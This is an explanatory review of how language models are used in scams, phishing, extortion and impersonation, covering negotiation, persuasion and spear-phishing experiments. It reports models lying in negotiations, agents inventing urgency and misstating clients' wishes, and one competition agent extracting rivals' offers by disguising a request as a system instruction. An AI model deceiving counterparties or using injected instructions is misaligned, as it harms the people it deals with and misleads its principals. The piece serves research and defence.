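# Scams, Extortion and Impersonation Written by Language Models: How the Risk Works, the Evidence and the Defences

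## What the risk is and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it. Offenders use these programs to write and translate messages that deceive people, threaten them or impersonate somebody else, and to keep those exchanges going. Such deception had been part of fraud and espionage for centuries before it became prominent in computer security in the 1990s and 2000s, according to IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*. In its first count of fraud involving AI, the FBI found that victims lost nearly $893 million in 2025, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That figure does not show how much offenders would have taken without AI.

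### An invented scam, from first message to payment

Ruth, a hypothetical victim, manages a dental practice and sings in an amateur choir. An offender finds both facts on her public profiles. He writes to her as Daniel, a tenor new to the area, and invites her to register for a joint concert on a web page that collects her phone number. He messages her daily for weeks, asks after her sister, and occasionally mentions that he makes good money trading gold. Eventually he shows her the platform he says he uses. It is fake, and any money she deposits goes straight to him. She deposits a small sum, sees her balance appear to grow, and deposits a larger one. When she tries to withdraw the money, he demands a release fee through the platform.

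Investigators at OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, divide scams like this one into the "ping" (outreach), the "zing" (arousing emotion) and the "sting" (taking money). OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) uses these terms to describe a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks. The ping was an unsolicited text message. One message promised more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, though some sellers charge under $10 for a thousand likes. The zing was motivational chat about earnings and bonuses, and the sting was a deposit or "handling fee" that the recruit had to pay to unlock larger rewards. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the zing as an attempt to produce either enthusiasm or panic. In Ruth's case the emotion is affection.

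The division is useful because a model may help a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another. In the fake-job case, ChatGPT wrote the opening text message, but apparently not the first follow-ups on other messaging services. Those would suit any conversation, so the offenders had little reason to generate new ones each time. Most of the network's requests were to translate a target's message into Chinese or the operator's answer into the target's language.

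The scheme is biased because it comes from one company's view of its own users. It fits best where a stranger has to win someone's trust. A message that seems to come from the recipient's boss can cover all three stages in a few lines, because the recipient already trusts the boss.

### The names of the techniques

Ruth is a victim of *social engineering*, which means getting someone to hand over money, access or information by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking into a machine. Some definitions in the *social engineering* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary mention only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while others include fraud committed by gaining the person's confidence and trust. The wider sense is the one that matters for scams, since Ruth never gives away a password.

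*Phishing* is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click a link, reveal data or pay. In one definition listed by NIST, it is "a digital form of social engineering". The offender's message was *spear phishing* because he targeted Ruth in particular and used her choir to do it. A standard concert invitation sent to ten thousand addresses would have been ordinary phishing. Experimenters who send test messages usually report the *click rate*, the share of recipients who open the link. It measures a first response, and many people who click would not go on to lose money.

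A *pretext* is the invented story that gives the recipient a reason to believe the message. The concert is Daniel's first pretext and the gold trading his second. *Impersonation* means posing as a real person, office or organisation in order to be believed or obeyed. Daniel is a made-up character, so the scam does not yet involve impersonation. It would if someone posing as a police officer then wrote to Ruth about an investigation into her payments. Americans reported losing $797.9 million to government impersonators in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

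Ruth also pays the practice's bills, which gives the offender a second way to make money from her. He could write to her as the practice's owner and ask her to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account. This is *business email compromise*, fraud in which a message that seems to come from a manager, colleague or supplier requests a payment. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* explains that the request often looks like routine business from a known sender. The definition in IC3's *Business Email Compromise* also covers cases where the offender has taken over a genuine account. Checking the sender's address doesn't help in those cases because the address is real.

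The scam as a whole is called *romance-baiting*. The scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. The older name, "pig butchering", comes from fraudsters, who spoke of fattening up their victims before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) called for "romance baiting" to replace it because, it said, the older name shames victims and deters them from coming forward. This also affects the evidence, since every figure for losses depends on people being willing to report them.

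*Extortion* is demanding payment under threat. Suppose Ruth stops paying, and Daniel threatens to send her private messages to her family. He now needs her to believe only that he will carry out the threat and that paying will stop him, even if she no longer believes in the gold or that Daniel is who he claims to be. He also has to choose how much to demand. He can get no more than her *reservation price*, the most she would pay before walking away, but he doesn't know that number, so they may bargain.

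One group of offenders may use most of these techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as law enforcement, telling targets to pay fines for serious crimes. Some operators used dating personas to build trust and then brought up cryptocurrency or gold, much as Daniel does. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses. Other conversations on the same accounts concerned workers' debts, disciplinary fines and escape attempts, so the person typing as Daniel may be a captive.

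### Models, agents and safeguards

On its own, a language model only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. People normally use a larger system built around a model, with a chat window, filters and other parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between an "AI model" and an "AI system". Whoever runs the system can begin the conversation with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the person chatting does not usually see. With different instructions, the same model can serve as a bank's help desk or a flirtatious companion. An *agent* is a language model set up to act over many steps, with memory and tools, without a person writing each instruction. If Daniel's operator pastes Ruth's messages into a chat window and copies out the replies, he is using a model as a drafting aid. An agent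 could read her messages as they arrive, look up what she wrote about her sister and answer while the operator sleeps. A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or monitoring accounts.

How well a safeguard works depends on where the model runs. A *hosted* model runs on the developer's computers and users send text to it over the internet, so the developer can inspect the traffic and close accounts. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it outside the developer's monitoring, and retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests. Public reports of misuse are therefore skewed towards hosted models. OpenAI could describe the Cambodian network because the network used ChatGPT, but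 no developer would have similar records of a group running an open-weight model on its own machines.

### The warning of 2021

Researchers worried about these risks before chatbots were in wide use. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". It classed fraud as "anticipated", meaning that the likelihood and circumstances of serious harm still needed analysis.

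They reasoned that because mass email was already cheap to send, a model might do little to reduce that cost. It might instead make the messages more effective, by producing personalised and compelling text in bulk or by keeping up a conversation over several rounds. Most scams of the time, they wrote, opened with an automated message and passed to a human as soon as the victim answered. If a machine could handle the first few exchanges and pick out the gullible respondents, it would save labour because the human would spend time only on them. They also expected models to be used to imitate individuals. Someone could train a model further on a person's past messages, then use it to write to a relative or colleague in that person's style and ask for money.

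Weidinger and colleagues had indirect evidence. They cited a 2017 experiment in which small models predicted a person's replies with some accuracy, and a conversational program simulated how a dialogue might continue in order to choose messages likely to draw a desired response. The experiment involved no actual or attempted fraud. Weidinger and colleagues also saw a difficulty for anyone building safeguards, because a satirist and a fraudster may use the same words to request an email in the voice of a famous journalist.

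Their section on fraud does not mention translation, which was a large part of what the scammers OpenAI caught used ChatGPT for. Personalisation, sustained conversation and imitation can all be tested now, and later sections examine each using experiments and recorded cases.

### Ability, effect and uplift

People who disagree about the danger are often answering different questions. One is whether a model can write such messages and will do so when asked. Researchers can answer this without involving any victims, by making requests and grading the responses. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Most responses gave little that an offender could use, and models that had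 been retrained to remove their safeguards gave the most. It concludes that text models offer "relatively minimal uplift" through the information they provide, unless someone makes an extensive effort to get round the safeguards. That wording seems to me to go further than the method supports, because an automated grader scored the text against a stand-in for web search, and the study included no offenders or potential victims.

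Whether the messages work better on people is a separate question that has to be tested on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that in experiments AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, but that evidence from real settings remains limited. In one experiment it cites, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system and by 9 points after talking with another person. The AI's advantage was therefore 8 points, and a professional scammer might have done better than the humans in the study. People also have less reason to guard their opinion on a trivia question than to guard their savings.

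The last question is about *uplift*: how much more harm an offender can do with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio,

U = (performance of the person with AI) / (performance of the person alone),

where the person alone still has a search engine and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If the person could not do the task at all unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the authors treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability. They also want a third condition in every study, with the AI working alone, to show whether the human contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output.

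A model can give a scammer uplift even when its messages are less persuasive than his own. In an invented example, Daniel's operator can keep five conversations going by himself, and 4 per cent of them end in a payment, an average of 0.2 victims. With a model drafting replies he can keep twenty going, but the drafts are a little clumsy and only 3 per cent end in a payment. That makes an average of 0.6 victims, so U is 3. In an experiment that compared individual messages, the model would have done worse than the operator.

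A model may also write very well but add little for a gang that already has staff, templates and translation software. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. When it does, free writing removes only the smaller expense. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the scam networks it had banned that year mainly used AI to scale up their existing methods and make them more efficient. This is good evidence that offenders find the models useful, but it does not give a value for U, because nobody observed the same networks working without them.

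Measuring the risk directly would mean helping people commit fraud, which no ethics board would allow. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend safe substitute tasks. They ask researchers to show that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about the real task.

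## Which negotiation and persuasion skills carry over to fraud

Fraud research needs safe substitute tasks, and negotiation and persuasion are natural candidates because they use many of the same skills as scamming. These include working out what someone wants and fears, estimating how much they would pay, framing an offer, answering objections, timing concessions, showing emotion and making a commitment believable. Models are now good at several of these skills. How much that helps an offender depends on which skills a scam needs, and a scam can work without some of the hardest ones.

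### What a bargain has that a scam lacks

Suppose Ruth's dental practice needs a new chair. She can buy an equivalent one elsewhere for $9,000, so she will pay no more than that, and the supplier would rather keep the chair than sell it for less than $7,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, write each side's gain from an agreement ω as

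s_i(ω) = u_i(ω) − b_i,

where u_i(ω) is what the agreement is worth to party i and b_i is what that party gets by walking away. The two gains together make up the "pie". At $7,500 Ruth gains $1,500 and the supplier $500, so she takes 75 per cent of a $2,000 pie.

For Daniel's fake gold platform, the same formula gives a pie of zero. Ruth deposits $5,000 and receives nothing, so she loses $5,000 and Daniel gains it. If she knew the facts, she wouldn't accept the deal at any price, so Daniel has to make her overestimate u, what the deal is worth to her. An extortionist instead lowers b, what walking away is worth to her, by threatening to send her private messages to her family unless she pays.

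The supplier has to offer terms he can deliver, and he may want Ruth's business again next year, whereas Daniel only needs her to believe him until the transfer clears.

### How well models negotiate

In 2022 Meta announced CICERO, an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances through conversation and may break their word. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. CICERO combined a language model with a separate planning system, so the result does not show what language models can do on their own.

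*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose models on 35 tasks drawn from negotiations between people. GPT-4 did best overall. In one set of dialogues, expert raters gave its replies 4.47 out of 5 for coherence and 4.04 for strategy, compared with 4.5 and 4.39 for replies written by people. GPT-4 was much worse at judging feelings. Its estimates of how satisfied the other negotiator was, and how much they liked their partner, had a correlation of only 0.39 with that negotiator's own ratings.

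Two years later, a model could compete with trained people. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 per cent of the value being divided. In a job negotiation with several terms to settle, for which the students had just received specific coaching, the students took 53.8 per cent, but with 40 sessions that lead could easily be due to chance. The property sale is closer to fraud because the only thing at issue is how much money changes hands.

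Models do much worse at finding terms that suit both sides. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated purchases, rides and rentals in which agents bargain over price and terms such as delivery speed or lease length. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. Yet the agents nearly always reached some agreement, and only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model.

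The low score looks reassuring until one sees how Liu and colleagues calculate it. For an agreement in the first round it is

10 + 80 × (4 r_b r_s) + 10,

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest joint gain available. If they split that maximum equally, the score is 100. If the seller takes all of it, the score is 20. An agreement that leaves either party worse off than no deal counts as a failure, so a perfectly executed scam would fail. A poor AgenticPay score is therefore no evidence that a model would make a poor scammer. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

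### Reading a person and finding her limit

Negotiators and scammers can both use friendly conversation to learn what someone cares about. A landlord who learns that a tenant most wants to move in by June can offer that date in return for a longer lease. Daniel asks after Ruth's sister because the answers tell him what Ruth worries about and what might move her to pay. But the landlord may have only one serious applicant, and he could lose the contract by misreading her. Daniel writes to many people and can drop anyone he misreads, so the weakness that Kwon and colleagues found in GPT-4 would have mattered less to him.

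Both also try to estimate a reservation price. The landlord wants to know the highest rent the tenant would accept, and Daniel wants to know what Ruth has saved and could borrow. In AgenticPay, an agent writes a private note before each message, recording its guess at the other side's reservation price, their likely tactic and its own plan. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from one open-weight model, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in bargaining between two parties and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets.

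Daniel depends less than the landlord does on estimating the other side's limit, because he can find Ruth's by trial. A lease has one rent, but Daniel asks for a small deposit, then a larger one, then a fee. The false profits on Ruth's screen may also raise her limit as he goes.

Some ways of finding the other side's limit work only on machines. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value for itself disguised a request as a system instruction, and other agents responded by disclosing the offers they were prepared to make. Ruth would not fall for this, but an agent buying things for her might. Even without such tricks, buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2 per cent more in the simulated retail negotiations that Stanford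 HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes.

### Offers, objections and concessions

Framing means choosing which aspect of an offer to emphasize. The chair supplier may quote his price as a cost per year of use, while Daniel describes a deposit as an opportunity that ends on Friday. When Ruth objects, the supplier can point to a warranty, but Daniel has to invent an answer. The supplier's answers must still be true when the chair arrives, whereas Daniel's only need to be believed until the next payment, after which he can replace them.

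Many of the tactics scammers use also appear in ordinary negotiation. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,030 negotiations in which pairs of people divided food, water and firewood for an imaginary camping trip. Participants received randomly assigned priorities and thought up reasons for them. The tactics labelled in the dialogues included small talk, pleading one's own need, pleading the need of someone else such as a child, appealing to fairness and playing down what the other person needed. A scammer who asks for money for a sick relative is pleading someone else's need. In the study, that tactic was associated with fewer points for both sides and lower satisfaction. That result may not carry over to fraud, because the participants were strangers in a task of about 20 minutes, while Daniel can wait until Ruth regards him as a friend.

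Models also use invented reasons. Zhu and colleagues had another model look for lies in negotiations between models, without telling it whose transcript it was reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4 per cent when price was the only issue and 23.3 per cent when there were several issues. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 46.8 and 6.4 per cent. Their explanation is that price negotiations depend on claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes, which the other side cannot check. Almost everything Daniel tells Ruth is also a claim she cannot check.

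Negotiators who lied more than the other side tended to get a slightly larger share of the value at stake, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lie rates. By contrast, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) found a correlation close to zero between an agent's misconduct and its own payout. The study ran 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models. Some agents worked from a written description of a client's wishes, while others could consult a simulated client during the negotiation. With a client present, payouts rose by 13.7 per cent on average, and misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of runs. This misconduct included false claims of urgency, such as threatening to turn to other buyers when there were none.

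The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Most of the misconduct that Pan and colleagues recorded was misstatements about the negotiation itself, such as exaggerating how far an offer had moved. Many of these may have been errors. Neither experiment tested the ability to choose a lie for its effect on a particular person, as a scammer does.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much the client contributed. When the client only told the agent to carry on, there was no gain in payout, though much of the misconduct remained. Briefing the agent properly at the start and then staying passive produced a gain of 7.0 per cent, about half the full effect. If this carries over to fraud, an operator who steers the model would do better than one who leaves it running, but the clients in the study were simulated by a model.

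Concessions carry over less directly. A supplier who lowers his price in ever smaller steps signals that he is near his limit, and the signal is credible because each step costs him money. A scammer can halve a release fee that he made up and look generous without losing anything. He can also risk asking for too much. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and agents that calculate their offers statistically. The statistical agents gained most, by making aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected. A scammer who has just met his target loses little if she refuses, but he has much more to lose after spending six weeks on her.

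### Emotion and believable commitments

In their negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more.

One entrant combined the two. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose designer told it to put rapport above everything and then use what it had learned to extract as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied. Romance-baiting follows much the same plan, but Daniel has no reason to care whether Ruth is satisfied after her last payment. All the counterparts in the competition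 were models, and models also rated their satisfaction. In a separate check, those ratings correlated moderately with people's, at 0.576.

A model can also learn which emotion to display and when. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, trained a small open-weight model on recorded negotiations between larger models. At each turn, one part of the system picks one of 28 emotions and another writes a message expressing it. In a simulated debt negotiation, the small model's average score rose from 8.8 before training to 72.2 after, counting failed negotiations as zero. A version trained without the emotional labels scored 38.4.

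Those scores come from 20 test cases and varied widely between them. In a disaster-rescue setting, the trained model scored 30.0 and the untrained one 37.9. Against one very small opponent, the debt-trained model scored only 13.3. Emotional tactics that work on one model may therefore fail on another, and Long and colleagues tested none of them on people. The study does show that someone can train this behaviour into a model small enough to run outside any developer's monitoring.

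People usually need a reason to believe a promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a kind of collateral. A trader who cheats loses future business, so customers have reason to trust him. Daniel has no reputation with Ruth, so he has to fake one with a convincing platform and a rising balance, or borrow one by posing as a bank or police officer. He also avoids a sacrifice that honest negotiators make. In the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues studied, models with a better reputation score than their opponent took a smaller share of the value being negotiated, by about 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation. A supplier may accept a smaller share to secure next year's order.

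Negotiators can also hold a position by claiming that they have no power to change it. In one run that Pan and colleagues recorded, a client called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Agents presented flexible wishes as fixed limits in 17.35 per cent of runs with a client and 2.92 per cent of runs without one. A scammer can use the same tactic by claiming that a platform's rules forbid any withdrawal before the fee is paid. The tactic barely affected payouts among the models, but a model can make another offer, whereas Ruth believes that she can't withdraw her savings until she pays.

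Extortion is a partial exception to the rule that an offender needs no lasting reputation, because an extortionist who expects more victims may want to be known for keeping his word.

### What negotiation researchers have said about misuse

People who build these systems have known about the overlap for years, but have mostly discussed it in brief warnings. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that improving cooperative skills may also improve coercive ones, such as deception. It also notes that cooperation among criminals can harm everyone else, for example when reputation systems on the dark web help them trust one another. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) treats deception as something to reduce while cooperative ability improves, citing the research on CICERO.

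Meta (2022) presented CICERO as a step towards agents that can negotiate with people, persuade them and work with them. According to Freethink's *Diplomacy game AI can negotiate, form alliances, and persuade people*, its researchers wrote that players often preferred CICERO to human partners. The researchers also took measures to detect harmful speech, but a filter for abusive language would do little against a scam, in which most of the messages are kind. A commentator in The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* thought that such a tool "could be easily misused" and noted that CICERO could easily keep up six conversations at once, an advantage unrelated to eloquence.

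Chawla and colleagues warned that systems trained on human negotiations might learn emotional manipulation, deception and misrepresentation. They recommended disclosing the system's identity and having people monitor it, which is good advice for a company but won't stop someone who intends to deceive. Long and colleagues give the most specific warning. They write that nobody should use EmoDistill to manipulate people or press them into decisions against their interests, and they name debt and financial decisions among the dangerous areas. But they also published the code, and anyone who downloads it can ignore the warning.

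Liu and colleagues ran a small test in which the model was the target. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped in an outrageous clause, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and an open-weight model consistently refused. This is encouraging for people who use agents to sell things, but it does not show whether the same models would help someone write such a clause.

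### From changing a mind to taking money

Persuasion experiments have one advantage over most of the negotiation studies, which is that they test persuasion on people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had those details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. It had no reliable advantage without them.

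Personal details mattered less in a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Inaccurate claims might damage a political campaigner's credibility, but they would be unlikely to deter a scammer, who already intends to lie.

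*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to fraud. Participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, 59.9 per cent. The model's deceptive advice lowered the earnings of people it steered towards wrong answers.

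The amounts were small, however, and the researchers had supplied the money. The stakes were similar in CaSiNo, where participants received $2 plus 8.33 cents a point, up to a bonus of $3 for winning every item (36 points). Ruth might search the web for Daniel's name or ring a friend before moving her savings, but she would have little reason to do so over $3. Participants had also agreed to take part and were expected to finish the conversation, whereas a scammer must first get a reply, and most people never send one.

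Agreeing with a claim is also a smaller step than paying. Ruth could decide that gold is a good investment and still buy it through her own bank. To take her money, Daniel has to get her to use his platform, enter the payment details and perhaps ignore a warning from the bank, and she can change her mind at each step. None of the persuasion experiments measured a sequence like this.

These differences suggest that the experiments overstate the danger, but others suggest that they understate it. The experimental conversations lasted minutes, whereas Daniel has weeks. Ethics rules also stop researchers from isolating or frightening participants. Averages can hide rare but large losses. Suppose a model's messages leave 999 of 1,000 people unmoved and persuade one to send $20,000. The average effect on an opinion scale would be close to zero, yet the offender would have made $20 per person contacted.

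The 7.6-point advantage in the quiz therefore cannot be used to estimate extra fraud, or even to set a lower or upper limit on it. But it counts against the idea that people will follow a machine's bad advice only when a skilled human is behind it. To get closer to the decision a victim faces, researchers have to record something people do in ordinary life without knowing they are being tested, such as clicking a link in an email.

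## The first message: do language models write more convincing phishing?

Many employers send their staff harmless phishing emails as training, so researchers can test a message on people who don't know which email is the test. These experiments provide fairly good evidence that a message a model has tailored to its recipient draws more clicks than a generic one. Their results conflict on whether models write better phishing than skilled people.

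### How a personalised message comes about

To tailor a message, an offender collects public facts about the recipient, sums them up in a profile, picks a sender the recipient could plausibly hear from, and writes the text. Daniel's operator did all of this by hand before he invited Ruth to the concert. A program can do the same work by using a search engine to collect web pages and language models to write the profile, pick the sender and write the email.

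A mistake at any stage carries through to the finished message. If the search finds another woman with Ruth's name, the email may congratulate Ruth on a rowing medal the other woman won. If the page about the choir is six years old, the email may mention a choir Ruth has since left. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool of this kind and judged 88 per cent of its profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8 per cent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 per cent described somebody else. Participants had already told the researchers their university affiliation and field, which helped the tool.

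A model given accurate facts about someone can still make errors, because it has to invent the rest of the story. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generated about 18,000 emails from 200 public Instagram accounts. An account mentioned eight or nine people, places and other named things on average, but an email contained 17 to 50, most of them made up. Only one or two details in an email came from the account, such as a hobby or a recent trip. Readers still found the emails less suspicious than samples of real phishing. But the emails were never sent to the people they described, so the ratings don't show how many of those people would have noticed the invented details.

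### A field experiment with 7,741 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent their emails to staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. A web search found information for 4,010 of the 7,741 staff addresses. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails, because there was nothing to tailor a message to.

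The researchers compared four kinds of email:

- **Tailored by models.** Small open-weight models, running on the researchers' own computers, read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose a sender from a list of invented academic contacts and composed the message. Typical subjects were conference invitations and offers to collaborate. The cost was about three cents an email.
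- **Tailored by a person.** A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same invented senders. He or she spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.
- **Generic, from a model.** GPT-4o produced three candidates, and the researchers picked an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.
- **Generic, from a person.** The researchers adapted a password-reset notice that the university had used in earlier training.

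Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, from a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, from a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the models' emails, which is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. They calculated the other three click rates from delivered emails. On that basis the models' rate is 10.4 per cent, so the slip makes their emails look slightly less effective than they were.

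A bigger problem is that the people who received tailored emails differed from those who received generic ones. Everyone who got a tailored email had left some trace online, but 3,731 of the 4,331 people who got a generic one had not. People without a trace clicked on 3.6 per cent of the generic emails delivered to them, and people with one clicked on 5.9 per cent. Some of those without a trace may rarely read their university email or have left the university.

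It is therefore fairer to compare only people with public information. In that group, emails tailored by models drew clicks 10.4 per cent of the time and generic emails 5.9 per cent (32 of 547). Tailoring multiplied clicks by about 1.8, less than the near-tripling reported in the paper's summary. The difference of 4.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2.3 to 6.8) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

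Czybik and colleagues also give a multiple of 2.74, which compares all the tailored emails, including the human expert's, with all the generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, says that tailored emails from models did 2.4 times as well as generic ones. In the paper, the 2.4 figure is for how much better the human expert did than the models.

### Why the people with the most online clicked least

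Czybik and colleagues found that model-tailored emails did worse when the model had a longer profile of the recipient. They divided the people who received these emails into three groups by profile length, and also sent generic emails to some people from each group as a baseline. The table combines the two generic versions.

| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
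| Middle | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Longest | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Tailoring made almost no difference for people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled so much material badly, paraphrasing it, dropping specific details and drifting off the subject. When a model had only a few facts, it repeated them, so the email stayed close to the person. The researchers support this explanation by measuring how many words passed from one stage to the next.

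The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Emails to the group with the longest profiles reused 17 per cent of the profile's words, compared with 18 per cent in the other groups. A difference of one percentage point seems too small to halve the click rate, and 17 per cent of a long profile may be more words than 18 per cent of a short one.

The recipients may also differ. A professor with a long web page probably gets conference invitations from strangers every week, many of them worthless, and may have learned to ignore them. People in this group clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they do not seem to have been more careful in general. But generic emails, such as a password notice or a staff survey, would not reveal a particular distrust of conference invitations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a person write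 to members of this group using the same profiles. If the person did much better than the models, the problem would be how the models used the material.

### What else differed between the emails

The emails differed in topic as well as personalisation. The tailored emails offered academic opportunities from outside contacts, while one generic email asked for a password reset and the other asked for help with a survey. Some staff may have found a conference more interesting than a survey. Staff had also seen password notices in earlier training, where 5.3 per cent of one group and 7.0 per cent of another clicked, so they may have learned to recognise them. A better test would be to send everyone the same conference invitation and add personal details for only half of them.

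The comparison between the human expert and the models is better controlled. Both wrote to people about whom information was publicly available, worked from the same kind of web pages and used the same senders. The expert got 24 clicks out of 99, and the confidence interval for that rate, about 17 to 34 per cent, is well above the models' rate. But one person wrote all 100 of the expert's emails, so the result shows only that this expert beat these small models, and a typical scammer may write much worse.

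A week before the first test email, the university had also sent staff training material and told them to delete anything suspicious, even if they thought it was part of the exercise. This probably lowered every click rate, but not necessarily by the same amount. Someone on the lookout for phishing may check a password notice carefully and still trust an invitation that mentions her research.

BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the staff had been warned and trained and the models were simple. But the university let the test emails past its spam filter, which may have made the effect look larger than it would otherwise have been. When the researchers tested their emails against the university's security systems, the systems flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the wording would seldom have given them away. A real campaign leaves other clues, though. Czybik and colleagues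 note that a filter could have caught their emails by the sender names, which they reused. Once a few recipients had reported the messages, a security team could have blocked the rest.

### The experiment in which a model matched the experts

Heiding and colleagues found no gap between models and human experts in writing convincing phishing emails. GPT-4o researched the targets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. These models are older than the journal version's date suggests, because the results came out more than a year earlier in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

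The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card, and divided them at random into four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked. Emails written by human experts and fully automated emails each drew clicks from 54 per cent of their groups. The fourth group received emails that a human reviewer could correct after the model wrote them, and 56 per cent clicked. Reviewers changed the text of 48 per cent of those emails, usually by only a word or two.

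With about 25 people in each group, these percentages are very rough. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent interval around 54 per cent is

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 25) ≈ 0.54 ± 0.195,

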